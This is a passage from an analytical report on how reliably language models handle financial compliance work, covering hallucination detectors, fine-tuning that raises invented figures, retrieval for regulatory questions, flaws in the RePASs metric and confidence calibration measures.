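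The paper reports no false-alarm rate for either version of the detector, and its test is badly suited to measuring one. Only about 430 of the test answers were free of hallucination, and all of those were failed attempts to write a false answer, so they may not resemble the ordinary correct answers a bank would see. The improved detector made about 181 mistakes. If 60 of those were false alarms, it would have wrongly flagged 14% of the hallucination-free answers, and its headline accuracy would still be 95.6%.

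### When hallucinations are rare

Most answers in daily use are probably sound, which lowers a detector's precision, just as rare true matches do in sanctions screening. Suppose a compliance assistant produces 10,000 answers and 2% of them, or 200, contain a hallucination. If a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the sound answers, it raises 180 correct flags and 490 false ones, so only about 27% of its flags are correct.

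The same detector would look far better on the test sets described above.

| Where the detector runs | Answers with a hallucination | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' test | 89% | 99% |
| PHANTOM | 50% | 95% |
| The assistant in the example | 2% | 27% |

The detector can still be useful. Of the 9,330 answers it doesn't flag, 20 contain a hallucination, which is about 0.2%, a tenth of the original rate. Staff have to check the other 670 answers, which takes 112 hours at ten minutes each, including 82 hours spent on sound answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an undetected error costs.

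The 90% catch rate is also an average across the kinds of error the model makes. If all 200 hallucinations were reasoning errors, and the detector missed them as often as the detector in Chen and colleagues' test did, 76 would go undetected instead of 20. A bank therefore needs to know which kinds of error its model makes before it can use a published catch rate.

### Inventions that a strict count overlooks

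Some tests avoid language-model judges and count only errors that a simple program can recognise. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, sort invented figures by how hard they are to detect. Level 1 is an amount with a currency, level 2 is a bare quantity such as "3.3 billion", and level 3 is a claim that implies a quantity without giving one, such as "debt remained stable".

They used these levels to test the common assumption that fine-tuning a model (training it further on examples from one field) makes it more reliable in that field. They started with Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023. They trained one version on 1,000 examples of financial writing tasks, and another on the same examples plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations. Each then summarised 240 texts, half of which contained no absolute quantities. The table shows the share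 of summaries that an automatic check flagged at each level.

| Level | Original model | Trained on financial writing | Also trained on concepts and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: amount with a currency | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| 2: bare quantity | under 4% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| 3: implied quantity | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

(The abstract gives 98% for the last model at level 1, but the tables all give 90.8%.)

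One source text said that data centre revenue had risen by 142%, without giving an amount. The original model repeated the 142%. The version trained on financial writing reported revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million, none of which was in the text. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of this version's summaries. Where the text had no absolute quantities, it invented an amount in 96.7% of summaries. This version seems to have learned what a financial summary usually contains and to have supplied it regardless of the source.

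Training on calculations made this worse, though a version trained only on calculations improved at arithmetic. It came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of 50 test calculations, while the original model never did. The choice of task could also hide the damage. A firm that tested only extraction of key points would have chosen the model trained on financial writing, which invents revenue, because that training raised the extraction quality score from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 5. The same training lowered the score for summaries from 4.7 to 1.6.

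A count of level 1 errors would have shown that these particular models were faulty, since overt inventions were their most frequent error, but it would have understated how much they got wrong. Two people checked 200 outputs by hand. Where they agreed on an error, the automatic check had missed one of 88 at level 1, 34 of 73 at level 2 and 16 of 35 at level 3. When a text contains amounts, the check counts a level 3 claim only if the same summary also has a level 1 or 2 error. A summary could therefore pass if it copied every amount correctly but added, without any basis, that debt had remained stable.

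In the flower-shop draft, a level 3 error might be "Cash deposits were in line with earlier months" when the file covers only a few weeks. That sentence contains no figure for a program to check against the file, and it is more likely than a wrong total to persuade someone to close the alert.

The strict count also treated correct output as wrong. It flagged 35% of the original model's summaries of real filings that contained amounts, but Li and Liu inspected these by hand and found that the model had copied the amounts correctly. Most of the level 3 errors it counted for this model were also faithful paraphrases. The table therefore makes the original model look worse than it was and the fine-tuned models look better.

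These results come from one small, old model and a modest amount of training data, much of it synthetic. Li and Liu acknowledge that larger models might keep more of their restraint. To check whether the amount of training was to blame, they trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. It invented amounts in 64.6% of summaries, fewer than either of the other trained versions, but it also tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for inventions. The study is a good reason to test fine-tuned models on texts without figures, but it doesn't show how the same training would affect a current frontier model.

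### Judges that err and answers that leak

Counting the less obvious errors requires someone to read the answers, and most large tests give that job to another language model. RePASs, a score for regulatory answers that the next section covers, also depends on models to assess support. (Some detectors instead read the model's internal states, which a later section covers.)

FAITH includes a check on such judges. Three models decided whether each of the 1,124 pilot numbers could be worked out from the context, and Zhang and colleagues compared their verdicts with the experts'. All three models agreed on 914 numbers, and their verdict matched the experts' on 902 of those. They split on the other 210. When two models considered a number answerable and one did not, the experts agreed with the majority in only 12 of 35 cases.

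A developer building a test from such verdicts would do well to require unanimity, which makes the test more accurate. But this would have dropped 24 of the 300 answerable numbers, and numbers on which models disagree are probably harder than average, so the test would also become somewhat easier.

Judges can score consistently and still measure the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Zollicoffer and colleagues (2026), who kept the reasoning that led to an answer but replaced the answer itself with the correct one. Several detectors turned out to rely on features of the answer rather than on the reasoning. Such a detector would be a poor safeguard for a sanctions file, where the reasons have to support the decision. Chen and colleagues' own test has a related weakness. They describe no human check of the verification pass that decided which answers were hallucinations,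 so any mistakes in that pass would have affected the detector's score. Answer keys designed by people can also be wrong, as the faulty birth dates in Huyut's sanctions trial showed.

Leakage is a different problem that occurs when a model has already seen the test material in training. FAITH is especially vulnerable because its sentences come word for word from public annual reports. A model may fill in a missing revenue figure from memory without using the table, and its score would then overstate how faithfully it draws on the table. Newer models are more likely to have seen the reports.

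One way to keep models from relying on memorised answers is to test them on made-up documents. Mantle's *Assets & Wealth Extraction Benchmark* tests how well models extract names, dates and numbers from synthetic investment documents, each with an exact answer key. It separates missing values from wrong ones and sorts the wrong ones by type, such as numbers that are off by a power of ten because the model missed that a table was in thousands. It also counts values that a model supplies for information that isn't in the document. These are the closest to what most people mean by hallucination, and a single accuracy score would mix them with the other errors.

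A bank could also apply FAITH's method to its own closed investigations, which are private and so unlikely to be in any model's training data. It would remove an amount from an old report, ask the model to restore it from the case file, and require an exact match. Unlike FAITH, the bank should keep some gaps that the case file can't fill, to see whether the model leaves them empty.

### Company filings and compliance files

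Even a fair score on filings may not predict how well a model does in compliance work, where a file usually leads to a decision rather than a single figure.

Some compliance tasks resemble work on filings. Taktile's *Realistic benchmarks for financial AI* includes a test of 104 cases in which AI agents use British and German registers to trace who ultimately owns a company. Ownership shares multiply along a chain (a person who owns 60% of a company that owns 50% of another has a 30% share of the second), so a program can check much of the result.

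Rating the risk of financial crime is much less like that. In *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*, O'Donoghue reports on a test by Cove Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models. Cove Labs gave models from four leading developers 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. The test ran from January to April 2026, according to Fintech Brain Food's *The Benchmark Will Eat Finance*. The best model gave the right risk rating 67% of the time and the other three between 46% and 53%, for an average of 53.8%. Cove Labs puts the industry's standard for automating such work at over 90%.

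The 33% error rate is not a hallucination rate, because a wrong rating can be a pure error of judgement, like the fourth sentence of the flower-shop draft, and a model can also reach the right rating by relying on an invented payment. Fintech Brain Food reports that the wrong ratings came with confident, well-structured reasons, which is evidence of overconfidence but doesn't show whether the facts in those reasons were false.

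The figures are also rough. The test had 342 evaluations, but running four models on all 110 scenarios would give 440. If each evaluation was one model rating one scenario, then not every model rated every scenario, and the margin of error on the 67% is about ten points either way. The models date from early 2026 or before.

A newer test comes closer to separating bad judgement from bad facts. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) describes a test in which Bretton AI, which sells AI services to banks, gave 14 models 79 money-laundering alerts to investigate. To pass, a model had to both make the right escalation decision and produce an accurate, defensible record. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate, at 43%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37% of cases and GPT-6 Astra 34%. All the models failed the same 24 cases, which may be very hard or may have a questionable answer key.

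The models matched the human analysts' decision in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of attempts had both a matching decision and an adequate record. In the remaining 37%, more than half of the attempts with a matching decision, the record was inadequate. A test that scored only decisions would have counted these as successes.

For 11 of the 14 models, errors of judgement caused at least 70% of the wrong decisions, and errors about the data caused the rest. If those models were wrong about as often as the average, errors about the data led to a wrong decision in at most about one attempt in ten, which is lower than the headline pass rates would suggest. That figure leaves out any false statements in records that accompanied a correct decision. A record can also fail because its reasoning is thin, so the 37% isn't a hallucination rate either.

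## Whether retrieving the rule text makes regulatory answers more reliable

Language models should be better at answering questions about what a rule requires than at rating suspicious customers, because the rulebook usually contains the answer. Retrieval grounding is the standard protection against invented rules, and Torres and colleagues found that it improved decisions on money-laundering alerts. There is good evidence that a search program can find the right rulebook passage most of the time. It is much harder to say how much more reliable this makes the answers, partly because a model with the rulebook and one without it get nearly the same score on the best-known measure of such answers.

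### From the rulebook to an answer

In an invented rulebook, clause 5.2 requires firms to report suspected fraud by their staff to the regulator within five business days. Clause 11.4, several chapters later, gives firms that hold client money only one business day. If an employee of such a firm asks a compliance assistant how soon the firm must report, the right answer is one business day.

The system that Deußer and colleagues built would handle the question like this:

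1. Before anyone asks anything, the developers split the rulebook into passages along its numbered clauses. The Abu Dhabi rulebooks they used yield passages of about 47 words on average, so an exception easily ends up in a different passage from the rule it modifies. Preparing the text is slow work. Gokhan and colleagues spent more than 300 hours putting the 40 documents into a common format.
2. A keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the question, with rare words counting for more. The usual formula is BM25. It is good at rule numbers and defined terms, but it can miss a clause about "employee misconduct" when the question mentions "staff fraud".
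3. A meaning-based search turns the question and every passage into embeddings, the lists of numbers described earlier for names, and looks for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. This catches paraphrases but blurs exact terms.
4. The program merges the two rankings. It divides each score by the highest score of its kind for that question, then adds 0.8 times the meaning score to 0.2 times the keyword score. Suppose clause 5.2 has 1.0 for meaning and 0.5 for keywords, while clause 11.4 has 0.95 and 1.0 because it contains the phrase "client money". Clause 5.2 gets 0.90 and clause 11.4 gets 0.96, so the exception moves into first place.
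5. The program keeps at most ten passages. It drops those that score below 0.7 and cuts the list off wherever the score falls by more than 0.2 from one passage to the next. The model receives what is left, with an instruction to combine all the obligations into one answer.

### How often the search finds the right passage

Deußer and colleagues tested the search on ObliQA, the question set based on the Abu Dhabi rulebooks. GPT-4 wrote the questions from the passages, so each question comes with the passage or passages that answer it. Experts from the Abu Dhabi authority checked 991 questions and said all of them were the kind they would expect. They judged 87% of the attached passages relevant, and another 9% relevant but not a direct answer.

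In the published dataset, the training and test questions draw on the same documents, so the passages that answer the test questions can also appear in a search program's training data. Deußer and colleagues therefore split the questions again, this time by document. The table shows how often the top ten search results included the right passage.

| Search method | Right passage in the top ten |
|---|---|
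| LegalBERT, before any tuning | 25.6% |
| After entailment tuning | 49.5% |
| After contrastive tuning | 73.2% |
| Full system, merged with keyword search | 77.4% |
| Keyword search alone (BM25) | 67.8% |
| E5-large-v2, a general-purpose embedding model | 75.8% |

LegalBERT is a small language model trained on legal text. Entailment tuning turns each question into a statement, hides about 80% of the statement's words and trains the model to restore them from the passage that answers the question. Contrastive tuning then moves the numbers that represent each question closer to those for the passage that answers it and away from those for other passages.

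Performance rose from 25.6% to 77.4%, but the starting point was very low because LegalBERT was not designed for search. Plain keyword search did far better than LegalBERT without any training. The full system scored 1.6 percentage points higher than E5-large-v2, which anyone can download. Even that gain may be slightly overstated, since Deußer and colleagues chose the length of training using the same questions for which they report results.

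More than a fifth of the right passages still didn't reach the top ten. If each passage independently has a 77.4% chance of being found, a question that needs two passages gets both only 60% of the time, and one that needs three gets all of them 46% of the time. About three-quarters of ObliQA questions need only one passage, and the new division removed some of those that need more.

Retrieval can also be worse on new questions. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) describes an entry in a competition on the same rulebooks. Keyword search combined with two commercial embedding models, one for law and one for finance, found 81% of the relevant passages for the public test questions. The final system found 69% for the organisers' hidden questions, even though it also re-ranked the best candidates.

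### Where the search goes wrong

Near-identical clauses can easily lead a search to the wrong rule, and they also lead to near-identical questions. Deußer and colleagues checked their data for duplicates and found 139 pairs of similar questions, but the questions in each pair concerned different obligations. For example, stress tests for liquidity risk appear under several rules. Similar wording also makes the search hard to train. In their trials, using similar passages as examples of wrong results made the search worse, and they point out that a similar passage in ObliQA is often a second right answer.

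An outdated version of a clause is the most extreme kind of lookalike. If the document store holds last year's clause 5.2, with a limit of ten days, next to the current one, both searches will give the two versions almost the same score. Only a date attached to each version can separate them. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists superseded provisions among typical errors, along with citing the wrong article of the right law. The models in that study answered from memory. Retrieval can prevent these errors, but only if somebody keeps the store current.

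A model may still answer incorrectly after retrieving the right passage. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) warn in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research tools, that a model may have seen a general rule so often in training that it follows the rule instead of the exception in the retrieved text.

A missing condition is probably the hardest failure to notice, because the answer agrees with the passage it cites. If the search finds clause 5.2 but not clause 11.4, the assistant will answer "five business days" with a genuine citation, and the firm will report four days late. To measure how often such gaps occur, Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, counted how often the top ten results contained every article that a question needed. They used 12 Korean documents, mostly about research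 funding. The subject isn't finance, but the structure is familiar: a statute sets a duty, a decree adds conditions and a notice gives the amounts.

Ordinary meaning-based search succeeded on 85% of questions that a single article answers. It succeeded on three of the 57 hardest questions (5%), which were conditional and also crossed documents, involved sanctions or had a similar complication. Ju and Lee's system, which follows cross-references from one article to the next, succeeded on 90% and 11% of these two groups. On questions from a US health-privacy rulebook with a flatter structure, all the methods they tried found at least 90% of the articles.

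The 5% figure may be too harsh. Fixed rules determined which articles each question needed, for instance by adding the same two provisions to every question about sanctions, and a practical answer might not need them all. Even so, a search that ranks passages by their similarity to the question will often miss a clause on another subject that changes the answer.

Even perfect search would not eliminate every error. Ju and Lee gave one model, Qwen3.6-35B, exactly the right articles. Its F1 score for matching the claims in the reference answers, as marked by a judge model, was 44%, compared with 38% when it used ordinary search results. Strict marking may explain some of the remaining gap, but some must come from how the model reads the articles.

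### A score that rewards vagueness

To measure the answers themselves, Gokhan and colleagues devised RePASs, short for Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score. It needs no model answer written by an expert, since it compares the generated answer with the retrieved passages. A small language model takes each sentence of the answer and each sentence of the passages, and estimates the probability that the passage sentence supports the answer sentence (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). RePASs keeps the highest probability of each kind for every answer sentence and averages them over the answer. A second model picks out the sentences in the passages that state obligations. Obligation coverage is the share of these that at least one sentence of the answer expresses, with a probability above 0.7. Then

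RePASs = (entailment − contradiction + obligation coverage + 1) / 3

which always lies between 0 and 1.

The invented rulebook shows what can go wrong. For the table, we assume that every probability is 0 or 1 and that the comparison model classifies "one business day" and "five business days" as conflicting.

| Passages found | Answer | Entailment | Contradiction | Coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
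| Only 5.2 | "Within five business days" (wrong) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5.2 and 11.4 | "Within one business day" (right) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 5.2 and 11.4 | "The firm must report suspected fraud" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Neither | "The passages do not settle this" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The wrong answer gets a full score because the search missed the clause that would have shown it was wrong. The right answer scores lower than one that gives no deadline, and the honest refusal scores lowest. This is an extreme case, but the same pattern appears in real data.

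As a control, Deußer and colleagues also scored the closed-book answers described earlier, which two small models wrote without any rule text. They compared these answers with the passages the models had not seen.

| Model | Passages supplied? | Entailment | Contradiction | Coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
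| Teuken-7B | No | 0.836 | 0.096 | 0.247 | 0.662 |
| Teuken-7B | Yes | 0.944 | 0.256 | 0.332 | 0.673 |

For Qwen, the sums are

- without passages: (0.883 − 0.081 + 0.169 + 1) / 3 = 1.971 / 3 = 0.657
- with passages: (0.894 − 0.189 + 0.301 + 1) / 3 = 2.006 / 3 = 0.669

(The published 0.668 differs only by rounding.) The passages raised coverage by 0.132 and entailment by 0.011, but contradiction more than doubled, which subtracted 0.108. The net gain was 0.035, or about 0.012 after dividing by three. If contradiction had stayed at 0.081, the score with passages would have been 0.705.

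Contradiction scores are low without passages because the answers are vague. A sentence such as "Firms should maintain appropriate reporting arrangements" contains nothing that a rule could contradict, and at least one sentence in the ten passages usually supports it. An answer that gives a deadline can conflict with every other deadline in the passages, including those for other kinds of firm. In the competition's results, answers by human experts had a contradiction score of 0.260, more than three times that of Qwen without the rulebook. The questions were different, but a small model working from memory is unlikely to contradict Abu Dhabi's rules less often than the experts do.

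The near-tie reflects a flaw in the RePASs score, since the closed-book answers misstated obligations and cited nothing. RePASs doesn't check citations, so it doesn't measure the main practical benefit of retrieval, that a compliance officer can look up the clause. Coverage, the component that best reflects whether the model had the rules, rose by nearly 80% for Qwen with retrieval.

The closed-book control doesn't show how much the passages improve accuracy, though. Deußer and colleagues didn't count the misstated obligations in either set of answers, and the closed-book runs covered only 132 questions for Qwen and 89 for Teuken, compared with 150 in the runs with passages.

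Chasandras and colleagues exposed the same weakness by running the model that RePASs uses to recognise obligations on the retrieved passages and submitting the sentences it picked out, word for word, as answers. These scored 0.947, compared with 0.859 for the human experts. When they had a language model rewrite each obligation as an answer to the question, the score fell to 0.562. Two other teams scored 0.97, and Chasandras and colleagues suspect that those systems also exploited the metric. RePASs compares an answer only with the retrieved passages, so if the search returned the wrong clauses, copying them would score just as well.

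### Training a model on retrieved passages

RePASs is also the main evidence for another remedy, training the model to use retrieved passages properly. Deußer and colleagues used retrieval-aware fine-tuning (RAFT). In 70% of the training examples, the model received the right passage mixed with three irrelevant ones, and in the rest it received only irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote the target answers, with instructions to use only the supplied passages and to say when they didn't settle the question. Between 150 and 200 examples were enough to raise the scores of three small models. Deußer and colleagues then tested the same trained models on questions about Australian court decisions.

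| Model | Abu Dhabi, before | Abu Dhabi, after | Australia, before | Australia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.668 | 0.725 | 0.642 | 0.581 |
| Teuken-7B | 0.673 | 0.713 | 0.559 | 0.586 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.594 | 0.666 | 0.477 | 0.453 |

The Abu Dhabi gains are more convincing than the totals suggest, because coverage rose and contradiction fell in all three models. Vaguer answers would have lowered both. Still, the models may mostly have learned to raise their RePASs scores by listing every obligation in the passages, as GPT-4o-mini did. Qwen reached the same 0.725 without training when its instructions included three worked examples. An untrained version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score, 0.735, but it listed nearly everything and also had the highest contradiction score.

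On the Australian questions, Gemma's coverage fell to 0.013. It kept producing the short, rulebook-style answers it had learned, which included almost nothing from a long judgment. Deußer and colleagues conclude that a firm under several regulators should expect to build training data for each. That seems prudent, but court decisions are very different from rulebooks, and the researchers didn't test whether training on one rulebook helps with another.

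They also didn't measure whether the models learned to report when the passages don't contain an answer. Every ObliQA question has an answer in the rulebooks, and as the table above shows, RePASs penalizes a response that reports no answer even when the search has failed to find it.

### What tests of legal research tools add

Lawyers have used commercial products with retrieval for longer than compliance departments have, and experts have graded some of these products. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues put just over 200 questions on US law to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, meaning they gave an answer that was false or cited a source that didn't support it. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in that the links led to real documents.

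One of their examples shows how a superseded rule can get past a citation check. The LexisNexis tool applied a standard for abortion law that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case it cited was real, and no court had overturned it, but it described the old standard. A program that looked up the status of the cited case would have found nothing wrong.

Those products are now more than two years old. A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), put 200 questions to three smaller legal products and ChatGPT in July 2025, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. ChatGPT searches the web by default, so the test didn't compare retrieval with no retrieval. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on sources, which seems to be mainly where their own databases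 helped. On 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, which is a bad sign for banks that operate in several countries.

Human lawyers scored lower overall than any of the AI products (69%, against 74% to 78%), although Vals AI thinks the lawyers' shorter answers may have lost points for leaving out elements the graders expected. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. The test therefore can't show whether the products that Magesh and colleagues examined have improved.

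*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) is the most useful recent comparison for compliance because it covers written rules instead of US case law. The study combined two search methods with four language models and tested them on 317 questions about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the body of law. GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest rate on the civil code (8%) and was among the lowest on the GDPR (20%).

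Only 1.5% of that system's individual claims about the GDPR were unsupported. But its answers contained 18 claims on average, so if errors were random, about 24% of answers that long would have at least one unsupported claim. A compliance officer who has to approve whole answers would find problems in close to the 20%, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise the 1.5%.

These figures are rough. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. By their definition, it can't exceed the ordinary rate, but for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the stricter rate is 17% and the ordinary rate is 8%. This may be because the two rates rely on different reference texts. The study also didn't include a test without retrieval, so it doesn't show how much retrieval helped.

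A legal expert wrote another 142 questions, many of which contained a false assumption. An example from the main question set is how the GDPR requires firms to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR doesn't require this, but a system that accepts the premise will look for passages about assessments and registries and build an answer from them. On the expert's GDPR questions, all six systems tested made unsupported claims at rates from 12% to 54% when the premise was false, and each did so more often than on general questions. The civil code results were mixed.

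### Searching the news instead of a rulebook

Banks also search the news for reports that link a customer to crime, which is called adverse-media screening. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system that does this with retrieval from the open web. It searches for the customer's name, downloads the top ten results and splits them into passages. For each document, a language model scores from 0 to 1 whether the document describes a person of that name, how negative the description is and how risky the reported activity is. The model then combines these scores into an overall risk score and writes a justification.

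Chernakov and colleagues tested three models on four groups of people. Average scores were 0.02 to 0.03 for prolific computer scientists (the clean group), 0.06 to 0.09 for people in prominent public positions, 0.17 to 0.18 for people on regulators' watchlists, and 0.73 to 0.86 for people under US sanctions.

The groups' average scores are in the right order, but averages don't give a miss rate. An average of 0.83 could mean that everyone in the group scored about 0.83, or that four people in five scored 1.0 and the fifth scored 0.15. The paper plots the spread of scores but sets no threshold and reports no error rates. The watchlist result is the least reassuring. People on these lists averaged below 0.2, even though regulators have warned about, fined or banned them, which is what this kind of screening should find. The high scores for sanctioned people may partly come from web pages that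 report the sanctions, and a bank already has the sanctions lists.

The clean group was also an easy test, because a search for a well-known researcher returns pages about that researcher, whereas a search for an ordinary customer may return an article about a criminal with the same name. The system first checks only whether the document describes a person with that name, so an article about the wrong person's conviction could pass this check. Chernakov and colleagues acknowledge that shared names remain a problem, that the search can miss relevant articles and that the system gives old reports the same weight as new ones. They also list the quality of the justifications among the things to assess, but report no grades for it. A bank can check that a rulebook collection is complete, but when a web search finds nothing, the customer may be clean or the search may have been poor.

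### What a better test would need

A better test would judge answers against clauses chosen by experts rather than the passages the search returned. For the question about staff fraud, the answer key would list clauses 5.2 and 11.4, the deadline of one business day and the condition about client money. An answer of "five business days" would fail even if it matched every passage the system had found. Graders could also catch omissions by checking the answer for each required condition.

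Each claim in the answer needs its own check against the clause it cites. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited source must exist, support the claim for the relevant jurisdiction and date, and still have authority. Ju and Lee make it easier to check that support by having the model list each claim under the article that supports it. Judged against an answer key, their full system with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the share of cited articles that belonged in the answer from 53%, with ordinary retrieval, to 66%, so about a third were still wrong.

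To check whether a system uses outdated rules, a test could include the same question twice, dated before and after an amendment. It should also include some questions that the rulebook doesn't answer and others that rest on a false premise. A system would earn credit for pointing out either problem, which it can't do under RePASs.

Having experts grade the answers is the expensive part, and a language model is a risky substitute. Rakhmasari and colleagues collected 2,138 questions about EU banking and markets rules, with the regulators' official answers. They trained a small model in several ways and had three judge models grade its answers to 100 of the questions. The judges gave the highest marks to a version that cited about five provisions per answer, roughly three times as many as the other trained versions. But its citations matched those in the official answers less well than any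 other version's, with an F1 of 0.18, compared with 0.25 before training. This measure counts a valid citation as an error if the regulator did not use it, so the true figures are probably somewhat better. Two of the three judges agreed with each other on citation quality hardly more often than chance would predict.

The official answers would make a good basis for a test because they come from the regulators. Experts could check that each answer is still current and add questions that have no answer. Each system should then be tested with and without the passages, as in Deußer and colleagues' control, because a high score with the passages doesn't by itself show that they improved the answers.

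## Whether a model's confidence reveals its errors

No compliance department has time to check every answer against the rulebook. If a model's confidence dropped whenever it was wrong, reviewers could check only the low-confidence answers. The cost formula given earlier also depends on reliable confidence, since a bank can't apply a threshold of 0.9995 to a sanctions alert without a believable probability for that alert.

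Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways, and some identify errors much better than others. The best measures help a reviewer find more errors in the same amount of time, but they still leave far too many undetected for a threshold of 0.9995.

### Four places to look for confidence

Suppose an investigator asks a model what share of the flower-shop owner's deposits went abroad. The right answer is 97% (€23,500 of €24,200). Whatever the model answers, its confidence can be measured from four signals.

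- **Stated confidence** is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "95% confident". This works with any model and costs almost nothing.
- **Token probabilities** are the probabilities that the model computed for the tokens in its answer. Software can record them as the model writes, but some providers withhold them. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of "true".
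- **Self-consistency** is the share of repeated answers that agree. Asking eight more times means paying for eight more answers.
- **Internal probes** are small statistical classifiers that read a network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to each token. A bank can only use one if it runs the model itself.

### Calibrated and still useless

A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help anyone find its errors. Suppose three systems each answer ten questions and get eight right.

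| System | Confidence in the 8 right answers | Confidence in the 2 wrong answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| B | 98% | 92% | 0.168 | 0.170 | 1.0 |
| C | 95% | 20% | 0.080 | 0.010 | 1.0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bands by confidence, usually ten bands of equal width. In each band it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

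ECE = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

All of system B's answers fall in the top band. Their average confidence is 96.8% and 80% of them are right, so the ECE is 0.168. With narrower bands that separated 98% from 92%, the ECE would be 0.2, so ECE figures from different papers may not be comparable.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. System A scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16, while a system that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25. Reporting the true probability of being right gives the best expected score, which is why people also use the Brier score to train models.

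AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

System A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so a reviewer with time for two answers would have to pick them at random and would find both errors once in 45 tries. The same reviewer would find both of system B's errors by checking the two answers with the lowest confidence, even though system B is badly overconfident. The Brier score hardly distinguishes the two systems. A firm with enough graded answers could also repair system B by learning to treat "92%" as a warning, but this would not work for system A, whose confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

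A model can be overconfident and still give higher estimates to the problems it is more likely to solve. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a test in which a model estimated its chances of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Its estimates still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled six of the 26 problems to which it gave at least 70%, and three of the other 61.

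### What models say about their own certainty

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of 11 models on six sets of questions, following a plan they had registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy depended heavily on difficulty. In one set of questions, the models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex who had reached a given age would die, and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34% when the true probability was 10%, and for the 20-year margin they stated 80.5% when it was 92%. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. A bank therefore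 can't assume that calibration measured on its ordinary queue, where most alerts are easy, holds for the few hard ones.

Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on the life-table questions, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 against 0.15 for the others. The study excluded 54 responses in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", which removed some of the clearest expressions of doubt.

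Those models date from 2024 and 2025. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, some of them newer, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the newest models but had the worst score, 0.367, so a bank that moves to a cheaper model of the same generation should repeat its confidence tests on the new model.

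A Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, and these questions were deliberately odd, such as one asking for the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. On a very different task, mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The stated confidence of some other models was usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points.

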